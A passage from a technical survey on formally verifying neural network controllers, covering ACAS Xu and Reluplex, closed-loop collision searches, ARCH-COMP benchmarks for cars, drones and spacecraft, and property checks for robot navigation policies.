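The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (3° per second). The system issues a new advisory every second. The last two inputs, τ (nine values) and the previous advisory (five values), select one of 45 networks. For example, N₂,₃ applies after a weak left advisory when τ is 5. Having separate networks for each previous advisory lets the system favour that advisory, which stops it from switching back and forth between two advisories near a boundary.

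Each network takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. That makes 13,305 weights and biases per network and about 600,000 in all, or 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

### Ten properties and the Reluplex solver

Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks, which later became a standard test. Each consists of a box of inputs and a condition on the output. Property φ₃ covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

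- Input box: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960
- Output condition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

Property φ₈ covers an intruder behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course, with 100 seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It applies only to N₂,₉, so the previous advisory was weak left:

- Input box: 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200
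- Output condition: "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score

Splitting each of a network's 300 ReLU neurons into its two cases would give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. It then repairs broken links one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs have failed.

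Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs are added. The solver must find an x between 0 and 1 for which the sum is at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0, then raises the sum to 0.5 by raising the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so its output is now wrong. The solver corrects this by raising the input to 0.5, which sets x to 0.5. The second neuron then has input −0.5 and output 0, which is correct, so the solver has found an answer without any case splits.

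In a comparison on eight simpler queries, Reluplex solved all of them. The linear programming solver Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSat two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none within four hours. The ten properties took much longer:

| Property | Situation and required output | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 h for the 41 proofs |
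| φ₂ | Same situation: "clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
| φ₃ | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 h |
| φ₄ | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 h |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 h |
| φ₆ | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 h |
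| φ₇ | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 violated | 11 h |
| φ₉ | Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 h |
| φ₁₀ | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 h |

Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network to check φ₃. For φ₈, it found an input at which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

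The 35 violations of φ₂ had a different cause. The networks are biased towards the previous advisory, so they can keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable, so the fault lay in the property, which ruled out behaviour that the designers wanted.

The Reluplex method is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could invalidate the proofs. Katz and colleagues monitored these errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness.

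ACAS Xu was still a benchmark in the 2025 neural network verification competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the time limits for all instances in a benchmark could total at most six hours. Reluplex took 110 hours to prove φ₁ alone. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the progress since 2017, because the hardware differs and six hours is the time allowed rather than the time taken.

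### VerticalCAS: the verdict depends on the pilot

The ten properties concern single advisories. VerticalCAS is small enough to verify easily in closed loop. In the version that Sasaki and colleagues specify for ARCH-COMP 2026, the aircraft approach each other horizontally at constant speed, and only their altitudes matter. The state is h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship; ḣ₀, the ownship's climb rate; τ, here the time until the aircraft lose *horizontal* separation; and the previous advisory.

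VerticalCAS has nine advisories: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, and six that call for a climb or descent of at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute, in normal or strengthened form. It uses a separate network for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. VerticalCAS selects the advisory with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu selects the one with the lowest.

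An advisory doesn't fix the ownship's motion, because the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. After "do not descend" or a normal climb advisory, the vertical acceleration a can be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, with g = 32.2 ft/s². After a strengthened climb advisory it is g/3. When the pilot already complies with a repeated advisory, it is 0. Each second, the state changes by

h′ = h − ḣ₀ − a/2

ḣ₀′ = ḣ₀ + a

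and τ falls by 1. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The previous advisory is clear of conflict and τ is 25. The property requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten steps.

Under the specification, this must hold for every possible choice of acceleration. With up to three choices per step, there could be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. For tools that can't handle so many, the organisers allow two simplified pilots. One always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

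The verdicts follow almost entirely from the equations of motion. Suppose the network orders a climb in the first second and the pilot keeps accelerating upwards at a constant rate. From a starting distance of 129 feet, the smallest vertical distances at the ten checks are:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | With a = g/4 | With a = 7g/24 | With a = g/3 | Verdict, middle pilot | Verdict, worst pilot |
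|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 106.1 ft | 108.8 ft | 111.5 ft | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | 97.7 ft | 102.8 ft | 105.5 ft | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | 88.7 ft | 94.8 ft | 99.5 ft | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | 79.4 ft | 85.8 ft | 91.8 ft | falsified | falsified |

At −22.5, the same network passes with one pilot and fails with the other, because a pilot who accelerates upward at g/4 stops the descent about five feet lower than one who accelerates at 7g/24. At −25.5 and −28.5, no network could pass because the encounter starts too late for any advice to help. Even with the hardest climb the rules permit, the ownship comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude from the closest starting positions at −25.5 and from all of them at −28.5.

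A "falsified" result does not mean a collision here either. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. After ten steps τ is still 15, so the aircraft remain horizontally apart throughout the period the property covers.

CORA and CROWN-Reach ran all eight combinations and gave the same verdicts. JuliaReach ran only the middle pilot, with the same results, and immrax was not run on this task. No run took more than 0.4 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom code because they don't support switching between several networks. Each proof covers one fixed pilot, so neither includes a pilot who accelerates gently in one second and hard in the next, which could lead the networks to a different sequence of advisories.

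### Working backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu is much harder to verify in closed loop because its encounters can last more than two minutes, and speeds, directions and distances all vary. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that no encounter starting more than 60,760 feet apart ends in a near mid-air collision, which for ACAS Xu means a horizontal distance below 500 feet while τ = 0.

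Bak and Tran made the conditions as favourable as possible. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep their speed, the sensors are exact, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately at exactly the advised turn rate. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, and that a real system has to handle noise, delays and intruders that manoeuvre, but they argue that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions.

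Their method uses two ideas. The first is to round the state to a grid before passing it to the network. All states in one grid cell then produce the same advisory, so a verifier can find that advisory by running the network once, whatever the network's size or structure. Rounding changes the controller slightly, so a proof applies only to the rounded version.

The second idea is to start from the collisions and work backwards, which avoids exploring the huge set of harmless encounters. During one second, the ownship turns at a constant rate c, and its velocity changes by

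v̇ₓ = −c·v_y and v̇_y = c·vₓ

These equations are linear, so the verifier can compute exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small sets. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 of them, counting the five possible last advisories and whether or not the aircraft fly at the same altitude.
2. For each set, compute the states one second earlier from which the last advisory leads into it.
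3. Run the networks on every grid cell that these earlier states touch, and keep only the cells in which a network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, the set is unreachable. If a cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, there is a path from a valid start to a collision.
5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, refine the grid and search again.

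The first search usually produced a real counterexample in less than a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | The ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but was too slow to get away |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | The ownship had already left the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
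| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | The ownship kept turning right while the aircraft lost vertical separation |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | The advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second encounter is the most worrying. The system advised no turn for seven seconds, and if it had continued, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away. Instead it issued 47 weak right advisories in a row, followed by mostly strong ones. After turning through almost 90°, the ownship was 254 feet from the intruder. Developers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them over many simulations. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

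The other cases suggest more specific faults. Bak and Tran think that a longer range might prevent the first collision, since the system could then order the turn earlier. In the fourth case, the advice changed direction just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point, the angle θ jumps from −π to π, so two almost identical situations lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The third case is marginal, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit.

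Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with only the networks, so their result does not show whether the lookup table would have caused the same collisions. The result also concerns an early prototype.

Bak and Tran did obtain one safety proof. Since most failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, they restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and used a finer grid. The search covered 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves the rounded system safe at those speeds, under the ideal assumptions and with one check per second. Checking once per second can miss collisions between fast aircraft. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they can pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous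 time.

### How often random encounters fail

Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 tests of that size under their ideal assumptions, with random speeds and directions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each test produced an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate fell to about one in 21 million.

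Random testing therefore shows that the system is unsafe, but it finds only the more common kind of failure. No collision in the same-altitude batches involved an ownship faster than 452 ft/s or an intruder slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found a same-altitude collision with an ownship at 882 ft/s and another with an intruder at 390 ft/s.

Sheikhi and Bak later turned the problem into a series of closed-loop benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The easiest vary a single quantity, such as the intruder's heading, and the hardest varies all the quantities at once. They also propose versions with position errors of 100 feet, inexact turn rates, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a detailed F-16 model with 16 state variables per aircraft.

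In a million simulations of the hardest case, about 0.0008% of same-altitude encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight. When it turned constantly in one direction, the rate rose to 0.04–0.06%, at least fifty times as high. Simulating only straight flight therefore makes the system look considerably safer than it is. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged that the available tools could not fully verify the hardest case.

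### Why the ten properties missed the collisions

Reluplex had proved φ₃ for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, yet the same set of networks still steered aircraft into each other. Both results can hold because φ₃ applies too late to prevent a collision. It covers aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at more than 1,900 ft/s, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Property φ₅ applies even later. It requires a strong right turn when the aircraft are at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet apart, which is already a near mid-air collision.

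The properties also cover few of the dangerous situations. In the encounter where the system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path, no state lies in any of the ten boxes. The first four properties require an ownship speed of at least 980 ft/s, but the ownship flew at 114 ft/s. Property φ₅ requires a slow intruder, and φ₆ requires one that flies in almost exactly the opposite direction. The other four apply only when the altitudes differ.

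Adding more boxes would not be enough, because someone would still have to decide which advisory is correct in each box. For example, extending φ₆ to all headings would require "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far away. That would have forbidden the early turn that caused the second collision in the table, but also the early turn in the first, where the ownship needed to start turning even sooner.

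Whether a weak right turn is safe at 54,000 feet depends on what the system advises over the next minute, which a step-wise property does not cover. Katz and colleagues recognized this gap in 2017 and suggested, as a next step, combining their solver with an existing analysis of safe regions for ACAS X to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

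## Cars, drones and spacecraft with known equations of motion

Whether a braking command is right depends on how the vehicle moves over the next few seconds, which a verifier can compute if it has the equations of motion. The closed-loop competition ARCH-COMP 2026 includes several such vehicles, ranging from a car following another, for which every tool finds a proof within seconds, to a docking spacecraft, for which no tool has proved the task as stated.

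### Adaptive cruise control

A car with adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. The competition describes each car by its position x, speed v and acceleration a:

ẋ = v

v̇ = a

ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

Here c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands. The car responds with a delay, closing about 63% of the difference between a and c in half a second. The last term represents air drag. A neural network sets c for the rear car every 0.1 seconds.

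As given earlier for this task, the following car must keep a gap of at least 10 + 1.4v metres for five seconds, where v is its speed in m/s. The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the following car at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m apart, and the lead driver then brakes with c = −2. At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 m, so the following car starts with at least 26 m more than it needs. Sasaki and colleagues report that all four tools proved the property. immrax took 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2.

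The task is also easy for the controller. In five seconds, the braking lead car covers about 139 m, while a following car at a constant 30.2 m/s covers 151 m. Even the smallest starting gap only shrinks to 67 m, which is 15 m above the property's minimum, so a controller that ignored the lead car would pass. But at the end of the five seconds, the lead car has slowed to 23 m/s and the gap is closing at more than 7 m/s, so the same controller would violate the property less than two seconds later.

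These starting ranges date back to at least 2019, when *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) kept them for the previous competition. Tran and colleagues also simulated closer starts, with gaps of 54 to 60 m, and found violations for all four of their networks, although the networks did brake. By the arithmetic above, a car at constant speed starts to fail when the initial gap is below about 64 m. The benchmark begins at 79 m, so it leaves out the situations in which the network's decisions matter most.

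The four networks had three, five, seven and ten hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Tran and colleagues trained them to replace a model predictive controller, a classical method that repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of driving. They divided the lead car's starting positions into ten slices of 2 m and verified each slice separately. The five-layer network passed on all ten slices in a total of 51 minutes. The ten-layer network passed on five, and the other five remained undecided. Simulations found no violation in those undecided slices, so the tool's approximations are a more likely reason than a real violation. The competition's network is the same size as the five-layer one, and the competing tools now cover the whole range at once in seconds, though on different hardware.

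The competition checks only this one braking manoeuvre, whereas the property on Landers and Doryab's list covers anything the lead car might do.

### Emergency braking

For emergency braking, Tran and colleagues did use reinforcement learning. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and the agent chooses how hard to brake, based on the distance d and the speed v. The equations are simple, with one step every 1/15 of a second:

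d′ = d − v/15

v′ = v + u/15

The agent outputs a braking force, so Tran and colleagues trained a second network, with 80 neurons, to convert force and speed into the acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes. A verifier has to analyze both networks at every step.

The agent trained for 1,000 episodes in the driving simulator CARLA, starting each one at 90 to 100 km/h and about 100 m from an obstacle. The reward included one penalty that grew with the force of a collision and another for stopping more than 5 m short of the obstacle. Without the second penalty, an agent could have earned the best possible score by braking fully at once. The agent instead learned to use most of the available road. In one run that began at 97.3 m and 25.6 m/s, the car stopped after 8.5 seconds, 1.9 m from the obstacle. Its average deceleration was 3 m/s², a quarter of what the simulated brakes could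 deliver.

The property allows this gentle braking. From a speed of v m/s, full braking stops the simulated car in v/12.5 seconds and v²/25 metres, so a car at 25 m/s needs two seconds and 25 m. Most road cars cannot brake this hard. The property requires that at every step the time to collision, computed from the current speed and acceleration, exceeds the time needed for a full stop. The car then always has enough road left for an emergency stop, whether or not the agent makes one.

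Computing the reachable sets was difficult because the second network takes both speed and braking force as inputs, so the analysis must track which speeds occur with which braking forces. Interval and polyhedron methods lost this connection, and their sets became useless after two steps. Tran and colleagues used star sets instead. A star set contains every point that can be written as a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights satisfy linear constraints. The speed and the braking force share the same weights, so they stay linked as the set passes through the networks. An exact version of the method took 831 seconds for 50 steps, while an approximate version took 104 seconds and gave nearly the same sets.

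For each range of starting distances, Tran and colleagues raised the speed until the proof failed. The right-hand column gives the highest speed from which full braking could stop the car within the shortest distance in the range.

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe for the agent | Limit for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 20–30 m | 7 m/s | 22 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
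| 40–50 m | 10 m/s | 32 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 60–70 m | 19 m/s | 39 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 42 m/s |
| 80–90 m | 24 m/s | 45 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The agent may be safe at somewhat higher speeds than the middle column shows, because the search stopped at the first speed without a proof. Still, the gap is large, especially at short distances. The agent's training probably explains part of it. Every episode began about 100 m away, so the agent rarely met a nearby obstacle at high speed.

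The proofs in the table cover 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds, which is less than half the time the car took to stop in the example run. They show that an emergency stop is still possible at the end of that time, but not that the agent will stop the car. A car at 26 m/s that never braked would travel 87 m in 3.3 seconds. It would not reach an obstacle 90 m away, but it would still violate the property because it would be too close to stop.

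Verification can avoid a time limit by first proving a general driving rule and then comparing the network with it. For example, if d is the distance to an obstacle and v is the car's speed, the condition d > v²/25 means that full braking can still stop the car in time. If the condition holds now, and every action either preserves it or is full braking, the car never hits the obstacle. A step-wise tool can check whether actions preserve the condition at all distances and speeds at once, because the check concerns a single decision.

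*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this idea to a trained agent that follows another car and chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine program decisions with continuous motion. The study proves an abstract driving model safe and derives from it a formula that the network's decisions must satisfy. Engineers can use the formula to verify the network in advance or monitor and correct it while the car is driving.

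### Platoons and the number of variables

In a platoon, several cars drive in a line and each keeps a safe distance from the one ahead. The platoon models in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) have eight state variables for four cars and 16 for eight cars. The study trained a network with 1,200 hidden neurons for each platoon and tested it in 1,000 simulations of 50 seconds each. The four-car network broke the distance rule in eight runs and the eight-car network in 40.

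The study did not try to verify these networks. It searched for a simple program, made up of linear formulas, that imitates the network and can be proved safe. The proof uses a polynomial E of the state variables that meets three conditions:

- E is at most 0 in every starting state.
- E is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- E never increases from one step to the next under the program.

The states where E ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains no unsafe states. While the platoon drives, the program acts as a shield. The shield predicts the next state from the equations of motion and, if the network's action would lead out of the invariant, replaces it with the program's action.

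The shield prevented all the violations and rarely had to intervene. Over five million simulated steps, it replaced eight actions in the four-car platoon and 1,080 in the eight-car one. In the larger platoon, the network often output the same unsafe action again right after a correction, so a single dangerous situation could trigger many interventions. The network still improved performance, as the shielded eight-car platoon settled in 38.5 steps on average, compared with 55.4 for the program alone. The safety guarantee comes from the program and holds only as far as the equations describe the real cars.

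Finding E becomes harder as the number of variables grows, because a polynomial in more variables has more possible terms. The study tested polynomials of different degrees with a two-hour limit. The table also lists the number of coefficients the solver has to find.

| Degree of E | Pendulum, 2 variables | Eight-car platoon, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 coefficients, none found | 153 coefficients, 173 s |
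| 4 | 15 coefficients, 23 s | 4,845 coefficients, 540 s |
| 8 | 45 coefficients, 24 s | 735,471 coefficients, none found |

For the pendulum, a degree-2 polynomial has only six coefficients but still fails, presumably because its shape is too simple to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. Degree 8 would allow a more flexible shape for the platoon too, but it has so many coefficients that the search is too slow.

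*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids this growth in computation time by dividing the platoon into pairs of neighbouring cars. A joint shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours and at that rate would have taken more than two weeks. A shield for one car and the car ahead of it took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the study reused it for every following car in a platoon of ten. The safety property requires each gap to stay between 0 and 200. Without the upper limit, a car could satisfy the property by never moving.

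### A quadrotor with twelve variables

The competition's model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The drone starts level and not rotating, but each coordinate of its initial position and velocity can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. It has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, within a horizon of five seconds.

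CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could not prove it, although simulations suggested that the controller works. After its developers narrowed each of the six starting ranges to between −0.004 and 0.004, JuliaReach succeeded in about ten seconds.

That is a hundredth of the original width in each of six dimensions, so covering the whole set would take 100⁶ boxes, or a trillion. At ten seconds each, the computation would last about 300,000 years. Splitting the initial set in half solved the wall example, but splitting is impractical here unless a tool can keep the boxes large or leave some dimensions whole. CROWN-Reach did both, dividing three dimensions into eight parts each and one into two, and leaving the other two undivided.

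Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. Another competition task, attitude control, has a rotating body with six state variables, each starting within a range of width 0.01. JuliaReach proved its property in seven seconds. The reduced ranges JuliaReach used for the quadrotor have a width of 0.008, so the size of the initial set seems to limit this tool at least as much as the number of variables. The competition's airplane has twelve variables, like the quadrotor, yet CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each falsified its property in under seven seconds, because falsification requires only one run that violates the property.

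A task's name also doesn't reliably indicate its size. The quadcopter in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* has only two state variables, and finding a verified program for it took 67 seconds. The property checked for the competition's quadrotor also differs from the usual one on Landers and Doryab's list, which forbids collisions with any object, because the simulation contains nothing to hit.

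### Docking a spacecraft

In the docking task, an active spacecraft approaches a passive one in orbit. The state consists of the active craft's position (x, y) relative to the passive one and its velocity in both directions. Its motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation for two objects that are close together in orbit:

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + F₁/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F₂/m

Here F₁ and F₂ are the thrusts, m = 12 kg is the mass and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the orbital rate, or one orbit about every 102 minutes.

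The task comes from a collection of training environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (Ravaioli et al., 2022). The competition's organisers used nearly the same reinforcement learning procedure to train the controller. They gave it the full position and velocity as input and limited its thrust with a smooth function instead of a hard cut-off. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and makes a decision every second.

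The property is a speed limit that depends on the distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

The spacecraft may travel fast while far away but must slow down as it approaches. Both coordinates start between 70 and 106 m, both velocities start between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s, and the speed limit applies for 40 seconds.

No tool proved this property for the whole initial set. CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. JuliaReach proved it in seven seconds, but only with the two velocity ranges halved. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no listed result.

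Sasaki and colleagues blame the form of the property. Most other competition properties set fixed bounds on individual variables, which a tool can compare directly with the sets it computes. Both sides of the speed limit inequality contain the square root of a sum of squares, so a tool has to approximate again when it checks the property.

Another possible difficulty is that the spacecraft can start very close to its speed limit. At the near corner of the initial set, where x = y = 70, the distance is 99.0 m and the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 99.0 = 0.403 m/s. The highest starting speed is 0.28 × √2 = 0.396 m/s, which is 0.007 m/s below the limit. If the spacecraft is moving towards the target, the limit falls as it gets closer, and with its engine off it would break the limit after about 11 seconds. It needs only about 0.008 newtons of thrust against the direction of motion to avoid this,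 but a verifier has to bound the speed to within 2% to show that the controller supplies that thrust.

Halving the velocity ranges lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and increases the margin below the speed limit at the same corner from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s. A spacecraft drifting with its engine off would stay within the limit for all 40 seconds. JuliaReach's proof therefore shows that the controller doesn't accelerate dangerously, but it doesn't show that the controller brakes when necessary.

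This proof also shows that a tool can verify the nonlinear property when the margin is wide. For the full set, CORA's developers report that its reachable set explodes over time, while simulated runs look stable. Such a reachable set would also prevent a tool from verifying a linear property, so the property's nonlinearity is probably only part of the explanation.

Even a complete proof would not cover the docking, because the spacecraft can travel only about 16 m of the 99 m to the target in 40 seconds. It would take nearly six minutes to arrive if it moved at the speed limit throughout.

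### Training a controller for easier proofs

The competition's navigation task compares two controllers for the same robot. The robot has a position, a heading θ and a speed v, and the network sets how fast the heading and the speed change:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = u₁, v̇ = u₂

Both commands lie between −1 and 1, and the network updates them every 0.2 seconds. The robot starts at rest, with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. After six seconds it must be in a goal region where both coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A square obstacle, with both coordinates between 1 and 2, lies directly between the start and the goal. The robot must therefore avoid the obstacle and still reach the goal on time, so a robot that never moved would violate the property.

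Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights based on individual states. For the other, the organisers trained on sets. They represented the uncertainty about each state as a set of possible states and updated the weights based on the whole set. The tools reported these results:

| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
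|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s, 640 boxes | verified, 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax | no entry | verified, 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the controller trained on sets, because it could prove the property without splitting the initial set.

Interval arithmetic can give very different bounds for two networks that always output the same command. Suppose one network computes its command as 10·max(0, x) − 9.5·max(0, x), and another computes 0.5·max(0, x). For x between 2.9 and 3.1, the true command lies between 1.45 and 1.55. Interval arithmetic finds exactly this range for the simpler network. For the other, it treats the two terms as independent and gets a range from −0.45 to 3.45, which is 39 times as wide. Better tools would account for the cancellation between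 these terms, but they still have to approximate many of the neurons in a real network, and large weights magnify the resulting errors.

The two networks earn the same reward, so training on individual states cannot distinguish them. Set-based training can distinguish them if it passes whole sets of states through the network and penalises wide output sets. This favours weights that keep the computed sets small, which is what a verifier needs. It also favours policies that act similarly in neighbouring states, so runs that start close together tend to stay close, and the true reachable set stays small as well.

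In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu and Zhang (2024) train controllers that a verifier can prove safe over a short horizon, then lengthen the horizon step by step, requiring a proof each time. For harder tasks, they train several controllers, each for a different part of the set of initial states. On five control problems, the verifier proved their controllers safe over horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. A neural network also models the environment, so the proofs apply to the real system only as far as that model matches it.

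A controller that is easier to verify is not necessarily safer. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both robots avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every starting position, so the two are equally safe by this measure. JuliaReach failed to verify the standard controller because of the tool's own limits. The controller trained on sets may cope better with noisy sensors, since its training included uncertain states, but the task has no sensor noise, so it does not test this. The competition includes only one network of each kind, so it is uncertain how much of the difference in computing time comes from the training method.

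## Robot navigation and internet traffic: checking decisions without a full model of the world

The robot in the competition's navigation task moves past a single obstacle whose position is part of the benchmark. A robot in an unfamiliar building also has known equations of motion, but nobody can specify where the walls are, so a verifier can't compute the sensor readings after the next step. Agents that control internet traffic pose the same problem, because their observations depend on everyone else's traffic. Researchers therefore mostly check these agents over one decision or a few in a row, and allow the observations to be almost anything.

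### Steering by seven laser beams

In mapless navigation, a robot has to reach a target without a map of its surroundings. Amir and colleagues used the Turtlebot 3, a research robot about 14 cm long and 18 cm wide. Its policy is a neural network with nine inputs. Seven are distances measured by laser (lidar) at 30° intervals across the half-circle in front of the robot, up to a range of 1 m. The other two are the target's direction and distance. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and outputs a score for each of three actions: drive forward 5 cm, turn left 30° or turn right 30°. The robot turns on the spot, so only driving forward can cause a collision.

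The property for an obstacle straight ahead is:

- Input box: the centre beam reads 0.135 to 0.185 m; the other six beams read 0.2 to 1 m; the target can lie in any direction but is not yet within reach
- Output condition: "forward" does not have the highest score

The sensor sits in the middle of the robot, so a reading of 0.135 m means contact. At a reading of 0.185 m, one step forward brings the robot into contact with the obstacle. The lower limit of 0.2 m on the other beams guarantees that the robot has room to turn. Driving forward is therefore a mistake whatever the rest of the building looks like, so this property needs no map. Two more properties cover an obstacle 30° to the left or right of straight ahead.

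The three properties about endless turning involve several decisions in a row, so checking them requires a link between one set of readings and the next. Amir and colleagues obtained this link by making the turning angle equal to the angle between beams. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings move over by one place and only one is new. A full circle takes twelve turns of 30°, for which a verifier would have to consider 12 × 7 = 84 separate distances without the link, but only twelve with it. A step forward changes all the distances in ways that depend on the shape of the obstacles, so the method doesn't work for forward movement, and a robot that drives around in circles would pass these checks.

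### Results for 780 policies

The 780 policies were trained with three algorithms, 260 with each. DDQN learns to predict the return of each action, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO also adjusts the policy directly but limits how much each update can change it. The table shows how many policies from each algorithm violated each property. Where the verifier left some policies undecided, the table also gives the number it decided.

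| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| No collision, obstacle slightly left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| No collision, obstacle slightly right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| No endless alternation of right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
| No endless left turns | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| No endless right turns | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

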